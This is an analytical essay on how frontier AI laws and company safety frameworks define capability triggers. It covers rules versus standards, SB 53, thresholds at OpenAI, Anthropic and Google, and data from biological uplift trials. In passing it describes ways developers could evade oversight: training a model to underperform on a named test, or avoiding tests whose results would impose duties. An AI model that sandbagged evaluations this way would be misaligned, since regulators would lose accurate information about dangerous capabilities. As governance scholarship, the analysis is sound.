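# Capability triggers in frontier AI law: between numeric lines and open standards

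## Rules, standards and tests of dangerous capability

A capability trigger is a provision in a law or a company's own policy that imposes a duty when someone finds that an AI model has a specified dangerous ability. The ability might be giving real help toward a biological weapon, or breaking into a company's network with no human directing the attack. The duty might be to protect the model's files against theft, limit who can use the model, or hold back its release. These provisions apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

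Lawmakers in this area worry about harms that are rare and very large. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. To avoid waiting for such an incident to reveal which models are dangerous, a law has to attach its duties to something people can check beforehand, or impose a general duty and let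 a court decide later what it required. Legal scholars have long debated the general version of this choice under the heading of rules and standards.

### When a law gets its content

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. To apply it, the police need to know only how fast the car was going. A law requiring people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a judge has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic to decide what speed was reasonable. Both examples come from *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000).

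The most useful definition comes from *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), which separates rules from standards only by whether lawmakers settle the content of a command before people act or a court settles it afterwards. For example, a rule on water pollution lists the substances that no one may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Under either law somebody has to find out which chemicals poison people, but the law determines when they do it and therefore who pays for it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to write and standards usually cost more to interpret and apply.

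Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* describes the same difference as one of delegation. A legislature decides which actions to penalise when it enacts a rule, and leaves that decision to a court when it enacts a standard.

The difference between rules and standards is one of degree, and a law's wording does not settle which it is. Suppose a statute forbids releasing "hazardous substances", but everyone knows that judges will follow a recent government study ranking substances by danger. Kaplow treats that law as essentially a rule, since a factory owner can read the study and know what the law prohibits. A standard can also become more like a rule over time. In Korobkin's example, a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once courts treat an earlier decision as establishing that an apartment without heat is uninhabitable, that part of the standard has become a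 rule, even if courts must still consider leaky roofs and insects case by case. A speed limit can become more like a standard if judges excuse speeding often enough, for reasons that no driver can predict, because drivers can then no longer learn much from the posted limit about how the law will treat them.

Kaplow's criterion fits best where someone acts, harm follows and a court looks back. Many decisions about AI models instead concern future conduct, such as whether a developer may release a model it has trained. Kaplow concedes that for licences and similar decisions, the contrast between "before" and "after" may lose its point, because the authority decides before the conduct takes place anyway. Even then, an authority can still state one answer for a whole class of cases or work it out afresh each time, and people still plan around the answer they expect. For capability triggers, the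 question is therefore whether a developer that is planning, training and testing a model can already know which findings would trigger the duty.

### Precision and complexity are separate matters

A lawmaker can make either a rule or a standard as precise as they like, though people often take "rule" to mean an exact command and "standard" to mean a vague one. Kaplow uses "precision" to mean how finely a command distinguishes one case from another. A single speed limit for every road in the country would be a crude rule. A judge who decides after a crash that 43 miles per hour was the fastest reasonable speed on that bend has applied a standard very precisely. Kaplow points out that tax codes distinguish far more cases than a jury would if simply asked what tax a person ought to pay.

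Complexity, the number of conditions and exceptions a person has to work through, is a separate property. Much of it comes from precision, but bad drafting also produces it. Korobkin imagines a law that gives the mother custody of the children in a divorce unless she is addicted to drugs, in which case the father gets it. The exception makes the law more complex, but a lawyer can still tell the parents in advance who will win, except in borderline cases of "addiction". The standard "take reasonable care" has no exceptions, but its outcomes are much harder to predict.

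This matters for AI law because the documents that set out capability triggers can be long and technical, and readers can easily mistake length for firmness. Forty pages on how to test a model do not amount to a rule if the company commits only to considering the results as a whole when it decides the outcome.

### Three ways to write a trigger

Laws and policies on frontier AI use three kinds of provision, and an illustrative sentence for each shows how they differ.

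A rule might require a developer to publish a safety plan if it uses more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to train a model. This is a compute threshold, the most common kind of numeric line. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those spent on later modifications to the model. A developer can tell whether the duty applies by adding up the operations.

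An example of a capability trigger is the rule "A developer whose model can help a person with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon must secure the model against theft." Its threshold condition, the part that must be true before the duty begins, describes the ability, the person it would help and the degree of help.

An open standard might read, "A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing catastrophic harm." Strictly speaking, this standard has no trigger, because the duty always applies and a more dangerous model calls for more care. California's legislators came near this language in the preamble to SB 53, where they wrote that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The operative sections impose more concrete duties on developers, such as publishing documents, reporting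 incidents and following their own published plans.

A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because a developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *From Principles to Rules* that capabilities, however, can emerge unpredictably during training. It therefore makes little sense for a company's duties before training to depend on whether the model will have a certain ability.

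### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A line fixed in advance will put some cases on the wrong side. A rule is under-inclusive when it permits conduct that its drafters wanted to stop, and over-inclusive when it catches conduct that they had no reason to stop. Korobkin illustrates under-inclusion with a ban on noise above 100 decibels at night, under which a partygoer can lawfully play a stereo at 99 decibels six inches from a sleeping neighbour. A limit can also encourage people to move up to it, for example if partygoers who used to play their music more quietly now turn it up to 99 decibels.

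Compute thresholds have both faults, and Schuett and colleagues explain why. Compute is an easily measured proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, so a threshold can go wrong if either proxy is inaccurate.

A numeric line can be over-inclusive. Suppose a company uses more than 10^26 operations on a badly designed training run and ends up with a general-purpose model weaker than ones already on the market. The company has crossed the line and must meet the duties that come with it, even though its model gives a would-be attacker nothing new.

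Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are an example of under-inclusion. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier of capability. He concluded that a line at 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company's largest models may still be above the line, but SB 53 requires a large developer's published safety plan to cover only those models that are themselves over the threshold.

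California's legislators knew about this under-inclusion and accepted it partly to spare smaller companies. They acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. A committee analysis from the California Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns.

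A capability trigger is meant to tie a legal duty directly to what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, whatever the model cost to train. Ability is still an imperfect measure of risk, since a model with a dangerous ability poses less risk behind strict access controls than as a free download. Switching to a standard of reasonable care would not eliminate the mismatch either. In theory, a judge applying a standard can fit the outcome to each case, but Korobkin notes that judges make mistakes, and that drivers who have to guess what "reasonable" means will sometimes drive too fast and sometimes needlessly slowly.

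### How developers look for dangerous abilities

Applying a capability trigger requires assessing what the model can do. This assessment is usually called a dangerous-capability evaluation, and it takes four main forms.

The cheapest test of dangerous capability is a question set. Testers ask the model several hundred questions, for instance on how to fix a failed laboratory procedure, and count the correct answers. They can compare the score with those of human experts, but it measures knowledge more than the ability to get something done. Agent tasks come closer to measuring that ability. Testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line and access to a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets without help.

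Other evaluations involve people. Human trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a version for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift, the improvement over whatever else people could have used. Expert probing is less structured. Specialists in biology or computer security spend hours or days questioning the model to try to get dangerous help from it, then record their judgement of how much it knows and where it goes wrong.

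Different kinds of capability test can give conflicting results. A model may answer most questions on a written test correctly and still give novices little help at a laboratory bench, where they often struggle with manual technique.

Developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will act on the results. In its framework, a company lists the abilities it considers too dangerous without safeguards, when it will test for them and which safeguards each one requires. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but SB 53 now requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model over the compute line to write, publish and comply with one.

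The statute requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous, or at what level. The law therefore uses both kinds of trigger in sequence. A numeric line determines which companies and models are covered, and a capability trigger that each company defines for itself then governs what happens next.

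### Who says the answer is yes?

A capability trigger is written much like a speed limit, but it is harder to measure whether a model has crossed it. The duty depends on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. No instrument measures "meaningful help" the way a radar gun measures speed in miles per hour, the unit on the sign.

Suppose a company's framework sets its threshold at "meaningful assistance to people with basic training". In a trial, 50 novices work with the model and 50 with only the internet, and 20 of the first group complete the simulated task against 12 of the second. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the company has crossed its threshold. They might differ on whether eight extra successes are meaningful, and a gap of that size could be luck. The trial may also have overstated the risk if the simulation was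 easier than a real attack. Or it may have understated the risk, because the novices had too little time to learn to use the model well or because a more determined tester could have drawn better help out of it.

The company might have settled these points before the trial by writing down how many successes would count, on which task and after how much effort. Its staff can then check the results against those criteria, much as a traffic officer checks a speed against the limit, and by Kaplow's criterion they are applying a rule. If they instead settle these points after seeing the results, with a release date approaching, the same sentence in the framework works as a standard, and the developer takes the place of the judge.

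## The parts of a capability trigger

A capability trigger can be divided into five parts, some of which a company can settle years before it tests a model and others it can leave open until the results are in. The threshold condition states which ability matters, for whom and to what degree. The test protocol is the set of tasks, tools and effort that testers use to look for that ability. The cut-off is the test result that counts as meeting the threshold condition. It is part of the protocol but is listed separately because a company can describe its tests at length without stating a cut-off. The decider is whoever has the authority to declare the threshold crossed, and the consequence is the duty that then begins.

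Drafters can fix any of these parts in advance or leave it to later judgement, and they can make that choice separately for each part. For example, a company might combine an open condition with a fixed consequence by promising to stop all work on a model once its board finds the model "too dangerous". Another might publish an exact test and score but promise only to "consider appropriate measures" when a model reaches that score.

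The parts also affect each other. If the consequence is severe and fixed, the decider has a reason to read an open condition narrowly, so a trigger that looks strict may rarely go off.

### The wording in force

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all revised their safety frameworks repeatedly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but was still applying the second version's thresholds in September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, its fifth version that year. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 2026, the latest of four versions that Google DeepMind lists on its site.

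OpenAI uses two levels. "High" means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" means it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic's policy distinguishes known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. It has no threshold for cyberattacks; those tiers are in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53.

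The table condenses the biological and cyber thresholds. Italics mark the words that call for judgement.

| Text | Threshold condition | Test protocol | Cut-off | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | "*Meaningful* counterfactual assistance", beyond 2021 tools, that enables people with a *basic relevant* technical background to create known threats | Automated tests, then deeper studies if the advisory group wants them | Scores set in advance, but only "indicative" | Safety Advisory Group; leadership can reject its recommendations | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before external release |
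| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enables an expert to develop a "*highly dangerous* novel threat vector", or completes the full making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | As above | As above | As above | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them against "*reasonably hardened* targets" | As above | As above | As above | As for High biological, plus safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
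| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "*many hardened* real-world *critical* systems" without human intervention, or carries out *novel* attack strategies from a high-level goal | As above | As above | As above | Halt, as for Critical biological |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Can "*significantly* help" people with *basic* technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with *serious potential* for catastrophic damage | Not specified in advance | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Maintain or improve current protections |
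| Anthropic, novel weapons | Can "*functionally substitute*" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Not specified in advance | None | As above | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Gives *low to medium resourced* actors uplift in reference scenarios, adding expected harm at *severe* scale | "Early warning evaluations" and other evidence | Adjustable alert thresholds, set slightly below the level | Not named; an "appropriate governance function" approves release | Recommended security level; safety case and acceptable remaining risk before external release |
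| Google, CBRN tracked level | Uplift creating a *material* risk of attacks that could cause *significant* but not *severe* harm | As above | None stated | As above | Adequate security; acceptable remaining risk before external release |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | "*Sufficient* uplift with *high impact* cyber attacks", adding expected harm at *severe* scale | As above | Alert thresholds, as above | As above | As for CBRN uplift level 1 |

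CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A safety case is a written argument that the developer has reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

### Which words need judgement

The most definite parts of these conditions are mostly the baselines for comparison. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's footnotes set the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google compares with no generative AI at all. A fixed baseline matters because AI models keep improving. A company that compared each release with models already on the market could find little uplift every time, even as the total help available to an attacker grew.

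Some descriptions of people are nearly as firm. Anthropic gives "undergraduate STEM degrees" as an example of a basic technical background, which is specific enough for testers to recruit by. It describes a well-resourced team as one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and it uses a "small number" of specialists to mean something like hundreds. "Without human intervention" is also mostly a question of fact, since testers can check their records to see whether anyone stepped in.

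The words of degree are much less precise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put no figure on "meaningful", "significantly" or "sufficient". A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 15% has raised it by half, or by five percentage points, and nothing in the three texts indicates which comparison counts. OpenAI's Critical condition for cyber is similarly vague. It requires exploits in many hardened systems, but "many" might mean five or five hundred, and protection varies so widely between systems that "hardened" does not identify a definite group.

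Even OpenAI's own restatement of that condition is looser than the original. *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 announcement that its Astra model had reached Critical, describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework also requires exploits "of all severity levels" and refers to critical systems, and its phrase "without human intervention" is stricter than "without a person guiding each step". A public summary need not include every qualifier, but a developer using the case to learn which findings count as Critical would need to know which qualifiers OpenAI had applied.

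A condition that includes a number can still be ambiguous. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, defined partly as a doubling of the rate of progress. In April 2026, after readers pointed out that the wording could refer to either progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the former. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research a great deal but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It also conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

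### From the condition to a decision

OpenAI has done the most of the three to set its cut-offs in advance. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. The biological tests cover sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses to answer.

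The score only prompts a review, however. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then makes what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. It can find that the threshold was or wasn't crossed, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. OpenAI also leaves the scores out of the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an outside assessment, found no clear mapping from the qualitative thresholds to particular tests or numerical values. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the framework which scores will prompt a review, though OpenAI's staff can know beforehand.

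Google's alert thresholds are also alarms. The company sets them slightly below a Critical Capability Level so that a model should not reach that level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and prepares a response. If the company finds that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible, because an alarm that every new model sets off is not informative. But a threshold restrains a company much less if the company can raise it after a model reaches it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

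Anthropic specifies the least in advance. The company explains in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It gave up prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they could miss emerging risks or prove stricter than the real threshold of concern. It now gathers evidence on each model and uses it to support its argument in a published Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must approve the report.

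A stricter cut-off can at least be drafted. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which an AI evaluation organisation wrote for a hypothetical developer, begins with a loose condition that a model could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost. METR then converts this into a measurable threshold, which a model crosses when it can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not recommend the figure and presents the document only as an example.

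A company using METR's cut-off would still have to choose the challenges and decide how much effort to put into getting the model to solve them. Once it had written those choices down, two testers would usually reach the same answer. The uncertainty would then be whether a model that meets the cut-off also meets the condition. Using the cut-off means assuming that a model able to solve eight-hour challenges can also do serious damage to a real, defended network. If that assumption is wrong, the testers will agree on the wrong answer.

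### What a yes leads to

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes capability thresholds as triggering additional "scrutiny and/or safeguards". The difference matters to a developer because extra scrutiny takes some staff time, whereas new safeguards can delay a release or limit who may use a product.

OpenAI sets the firmest consequence of the three. When a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This consequence is close to a rule, though the trigger's condition, which refers to "many hardened" systems, is closer to an open standard. OpenAI still controls how long the halt lasts, because it writes the Critical standard itself.

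The consequence of reaching High is less fixed. OpenAI may not deploy the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the framework requires the company to act but does not specify how much it must do. OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and announce the change, and the change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk and must leave OpenAI more protective than the competitor. This exception partly offsets the 2021 baseline, which prevents other companies' models from affecting whether a model counts as High, because those models can still affect how OpenAI responds.

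Under Google's framework, if the assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model has reached one, Google weighs the remaining risk, taking into account what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The framework's security level is a recommendation, and Google may decide that different security is adequate. Only a finding that the model has reached no level has a fixed effect. Because such a finding ends the inquiry even when it is mistaken, the meaning of words such as "severe" and "sufficient" in the condition matters a great deal.

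Anthropic used to attach firmer consequences to passing a capability threshold. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a higher set of safeguards, called ASL-3, before the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold, although it allowed interim measures if Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place immediately. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time.

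In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It declines to bind itself unconditionally to the recommendations as a whole because, it argues, if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. That may be a good reason for the change, but the parts of the resulting trigger have little in common. The condition for novel weapons is the most detailed in the table, and when a model meets it, Anthropic must maintain protections as strong as those it already has, extend them to more uses and advise policymakers.

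### Where a threshold comes from

A company also needs a reason to put the threshold at one level of ability and not another. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, defined by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. They propose that companies then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because estimates of risk are still too unreliable to use directly. They also regard governments as the most appropriate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

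A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the steps connect. Suppose ten people a year try to make a deadly pathogen, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding with existing tools. The yearly risk of an attack is then about one in 10,000. A government decides that an AI model may add at most another one in 10,000 to that risk. A model that doubles each person's chance of success would reach this limit, so the capability threshold for "meaningful" uplift should be a doubling. If twenty people a year were trying, the same limit would allow only a 50% increase in each person's chance.

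The risk threshold also determines how good the safeguards must be. Suppose a more capable model multiplies each person's chance of success by eleven. Without safeguards, it would add ten in 10,000 to the yearly risk from the original ten people. If safeguards prevent nine of the ten from getting any help, the added risk falls back to one in 10,000, the most the government will accept.

Nobody knows how many people are trying to make a pathogen or how likely they are to succeed. Estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and a company could adjust them until they justified the threshold it wanted. But a company that leaves the estimates out still depends on them, because choosing a level of ability as its threshold implicitly judges the risk below that level to be tolerable. Without a stated risk level, nobody else can check that judgement, and nobody can say whether "meaningful"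 should mean 10% more successes or five times as many, whether the biological threshold is as cautious as the cyber one, or how much the safeguards must achieve to be "sufficient".

OpenAI's risk thresholds specify how severe a harm must be but not how likely. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and its thresholds refer only to a "meaningful" increase in the risk of such harm. California's SB 53 sets the severity much lower, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under the statute without risking harm that OpenAI would count as severe. OpenAI's separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

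Google's wording blurs the distinction between the two kinds of threshold. "Expected harm" normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model meets Google's condition when it adds enough risk. The framework puts no number on "severe scale". To apply the condition literally, an assessor would have to estimate the likelihood of attacks and the damage they would do. Koessler and her colleagues recommend capability thresholds largely so that decision-makers do not have to make that estimate. Google may avoid it in practice by testing models against its reference scenarios, but the framework does not specify those scenarios.

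### Capability metrics and what the developer knew

A legislature writing a capability trigger must also decide how to specify the ability and whether the duty should depend on what the developer knew about it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, discusses both choices in its 2024 paper on the legal definition of "frontier model".

A law can specify an ability with a metric, such as a score of 80% on a named test. A developer can then run the test to check whether the law covers its model. But a score that only the best models reach one year may be ordinary the next, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law can train its model to do badly on the test. A description of the ability, such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon", lasts longer and is harder to evade, but makes it harder for a developer to tell in advance whether the law covers its model.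 Legislators can combine the two by putting the description in the statute and letting an agency name and update the tests. A legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) covers models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and adds revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers.

Suppose a law imposes duties on the developer of any model that has a dangerous ability, whether or not the developer knows about it. A company might test its model carefully, find nothing and release it. Six months later, a user might discover a way of prompting the model to give expert help with a pathogen. The company would have been in breach since the day of release, even though no test available then would have revealed the ability. Such a law gives developers a strong incentive to test, but they cannot be sure they are complying, however hard they try.

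If the duty begins only when the developer *knows* of the ability, an honest company can't be held liable for an ability it didn't know about. But the same rule protects a company that avoids testing its model for biological weapons capability, or stops its testers when the early results look bad. A trigger based on actual knowledge therefore gives developers a reason not to find out what their models can do, and that reason is strongest in the cases where regulators most need the information.

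The usual compromise is to cover a developer that "knew or should have known" of the ability. A company then can't protect itself by choosing not to look for it. But a court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have discovered, which depends on which tests it should have run, how much effort it should have spent and how seriously it should have taken an ambiguous result. Even if a legislature writes a precise condition, with a named baseline and a named group of users, the words "should have known" still require judgement. SB 53 raises a similar question by limiting catastrophic risk to "foreseeable" risks.

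Legislators can limit this uncertainty by defining what counts as knowledge. A law could treat a developer as knowing of an ability if the model exceeds a given score on an official test, and as not knowing of it if the developer ran the test properly and the model fell short. This replaces most of the "should have known" standard with a rule, but it also protects a developer whose staff had good reason to distrust the test, unless the law makes an exception for such cases.

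### A statute that says only "meaningful uplift"

A legislature could require a licence before anyone releases "a model able to provide meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon, and add no further detail. The consequence would be clear, because a developer would not be allowed to release such a model without a licence.

Two companies with identical models could in good faith read the condition differently. One might give its model to biology graduates, compare them with graduates using the tools of 2021, and find a large improvement. The other might compare its users with people who have today's free chatbots and find almost none. It might also test the model on trained virologists, who needed little help to begin with. The statute rules out neither reading. The word "able" is equally ambiguous. It could refer to the model as customers will receive it, with its refusals in place, or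 to what a skilled attacker could get out of it after weeks of further training.

The statute includes no test protocol or cut-off, so each developer will design its own test and decide afterwards whether the result is "meaningful". The statute also doesn't specify who decides whether a model meets the trigger. In practice the developer decides first, by applying for a licence or not, and a court decides later if a prosecutor brings a case. There is no provision on knowledge either, so a court would have to work out whether a developer that tested in good faith and found nothing had still broken the law.

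Courts could gradually settle what "meaningful" means, as they did with "habitable" in Korobkin's example, but there are far fewer frontier model developers than landlords, so cases would probably be rare. Years might pass before a judge heard a case on uplift, and by then the models and the tests would have changed.

A legislature could borrow two of these parts from the companies' frameworks, defining the users as people with undergraduate degrees, as Anthropic does, and the baseline as the tools available in 2021, as OpenAI does. Neither company gives a figure for the degree of help, so the legislature would have to set one. For example, it could require a licence if science graduates succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it, in a trial that follows an agency's published protocol and whose result the agency certifies. All five parts would then be fixed before anyone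 ran the trial. A model that made graduates 1.9 times as likely to succeed would not need a licence, and neither would one that did not help graduates but let an experienced virologist finish a year's work in a month.

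## What counts as meaningful uplift toward biological weapons

Suppose a law requires a licence for any model that makes science graduates at least twice as likely to succeed at a set task. Whoever writes the trial protocol still has to choose the task, and the leading models of 2025 would probably have needed a licence if the task were planning but not if it were laboratory work. In a trial that Anthropic ran that year, novices who used Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as novices who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory, and those who had Claude Opus 4 and competing models finished the work slightly less often than those who had no AI.

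A drafter who uses the phrase "meaningful uplift" also has to decide who is being helped, what those people could have used instead, and how much better they have to do for the uplift to count.

### Ratios, points and odds

A drafter has to choose a unit before choosing a number. Suppose one model raises people's success rate on a task from 25% to 63%, and another raises it on a much harder task from 1% to 5%.

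| Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points | 5.1 |
| 1% | 5% | 5.0 | 4 points | 5.2 |

A cut-off of "three times as likely to succeed" would cover only the model that raised people's success rate from 1% to 5%, while a cut-off of "20 percentage points more" would cover only the model that raised it from 25% to 63%. The two models are almost equal when measured by odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of successes per attempt.

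Of the three measures, the gain in points is the closest to actual harm. If a hundred people attempt each task, one model produces 38 extra successes and the other produces four. But a trial usually covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Suppose only one in a thousand people who succeed in the trial could complete the rest, with or without the model. Then the success rates of 25% and 63% fall to 0.025% and 0.063%. The gain drops from 38 points to 0.038, while the ratio stays at 2.5. Ratios therefore carry over better from a trial to a real attack, provided the model gives no help with the remaining steps.

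Ratios also have a ceiling. People who already succeed a quarter of the time can do at most four times better, and this limit appears to have affected Anthropic's planning trial. The company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a detailed acquisition plan, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude with its safeguards removed averaged 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4.

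Anthropic had set two cut-offs. Uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result, 2.53 times, was below both, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and applied stronger safeguards.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. No model could have reached the upper cut-off unless scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic also expressed that cut-off as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, and Ho and Berg had to guess at the formula. If raw uplift means the gain divided by the assisted group's score, 0.8 is the same cut-off as five times the baseline. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, a group that starts at 25% can't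 reach it either.

The groups were also very small. Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either side of each average. Within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both cut-offs.

The percentages are also scores for plans, not probabilities of success. Every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude. If Deloitte had counted only plans free of such errors, both groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift.

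### Planning, computer work and the laboratory

Making a weapon involves biology work as well as planning. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested the part of that work that people can do at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems. Most did a single task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without AI.

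Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a gain of about 12 percentage points and a plain ratio of about 3.4. If a statute set its cut-off at "four times", a regulator could cite the odds ratio to argue that the result meets it, and a developer could cite the plain ratio to argue that it doesn't.

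Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial of novices in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Neither group received any laboratory training beyond safety.

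Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two fewer successes in the internet group would have raised the ratio to 1.3. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

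Other outcomes from the same trial favored the group with AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people reached each one. For 21 of the steps, the share was larger in the AI group. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies success by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

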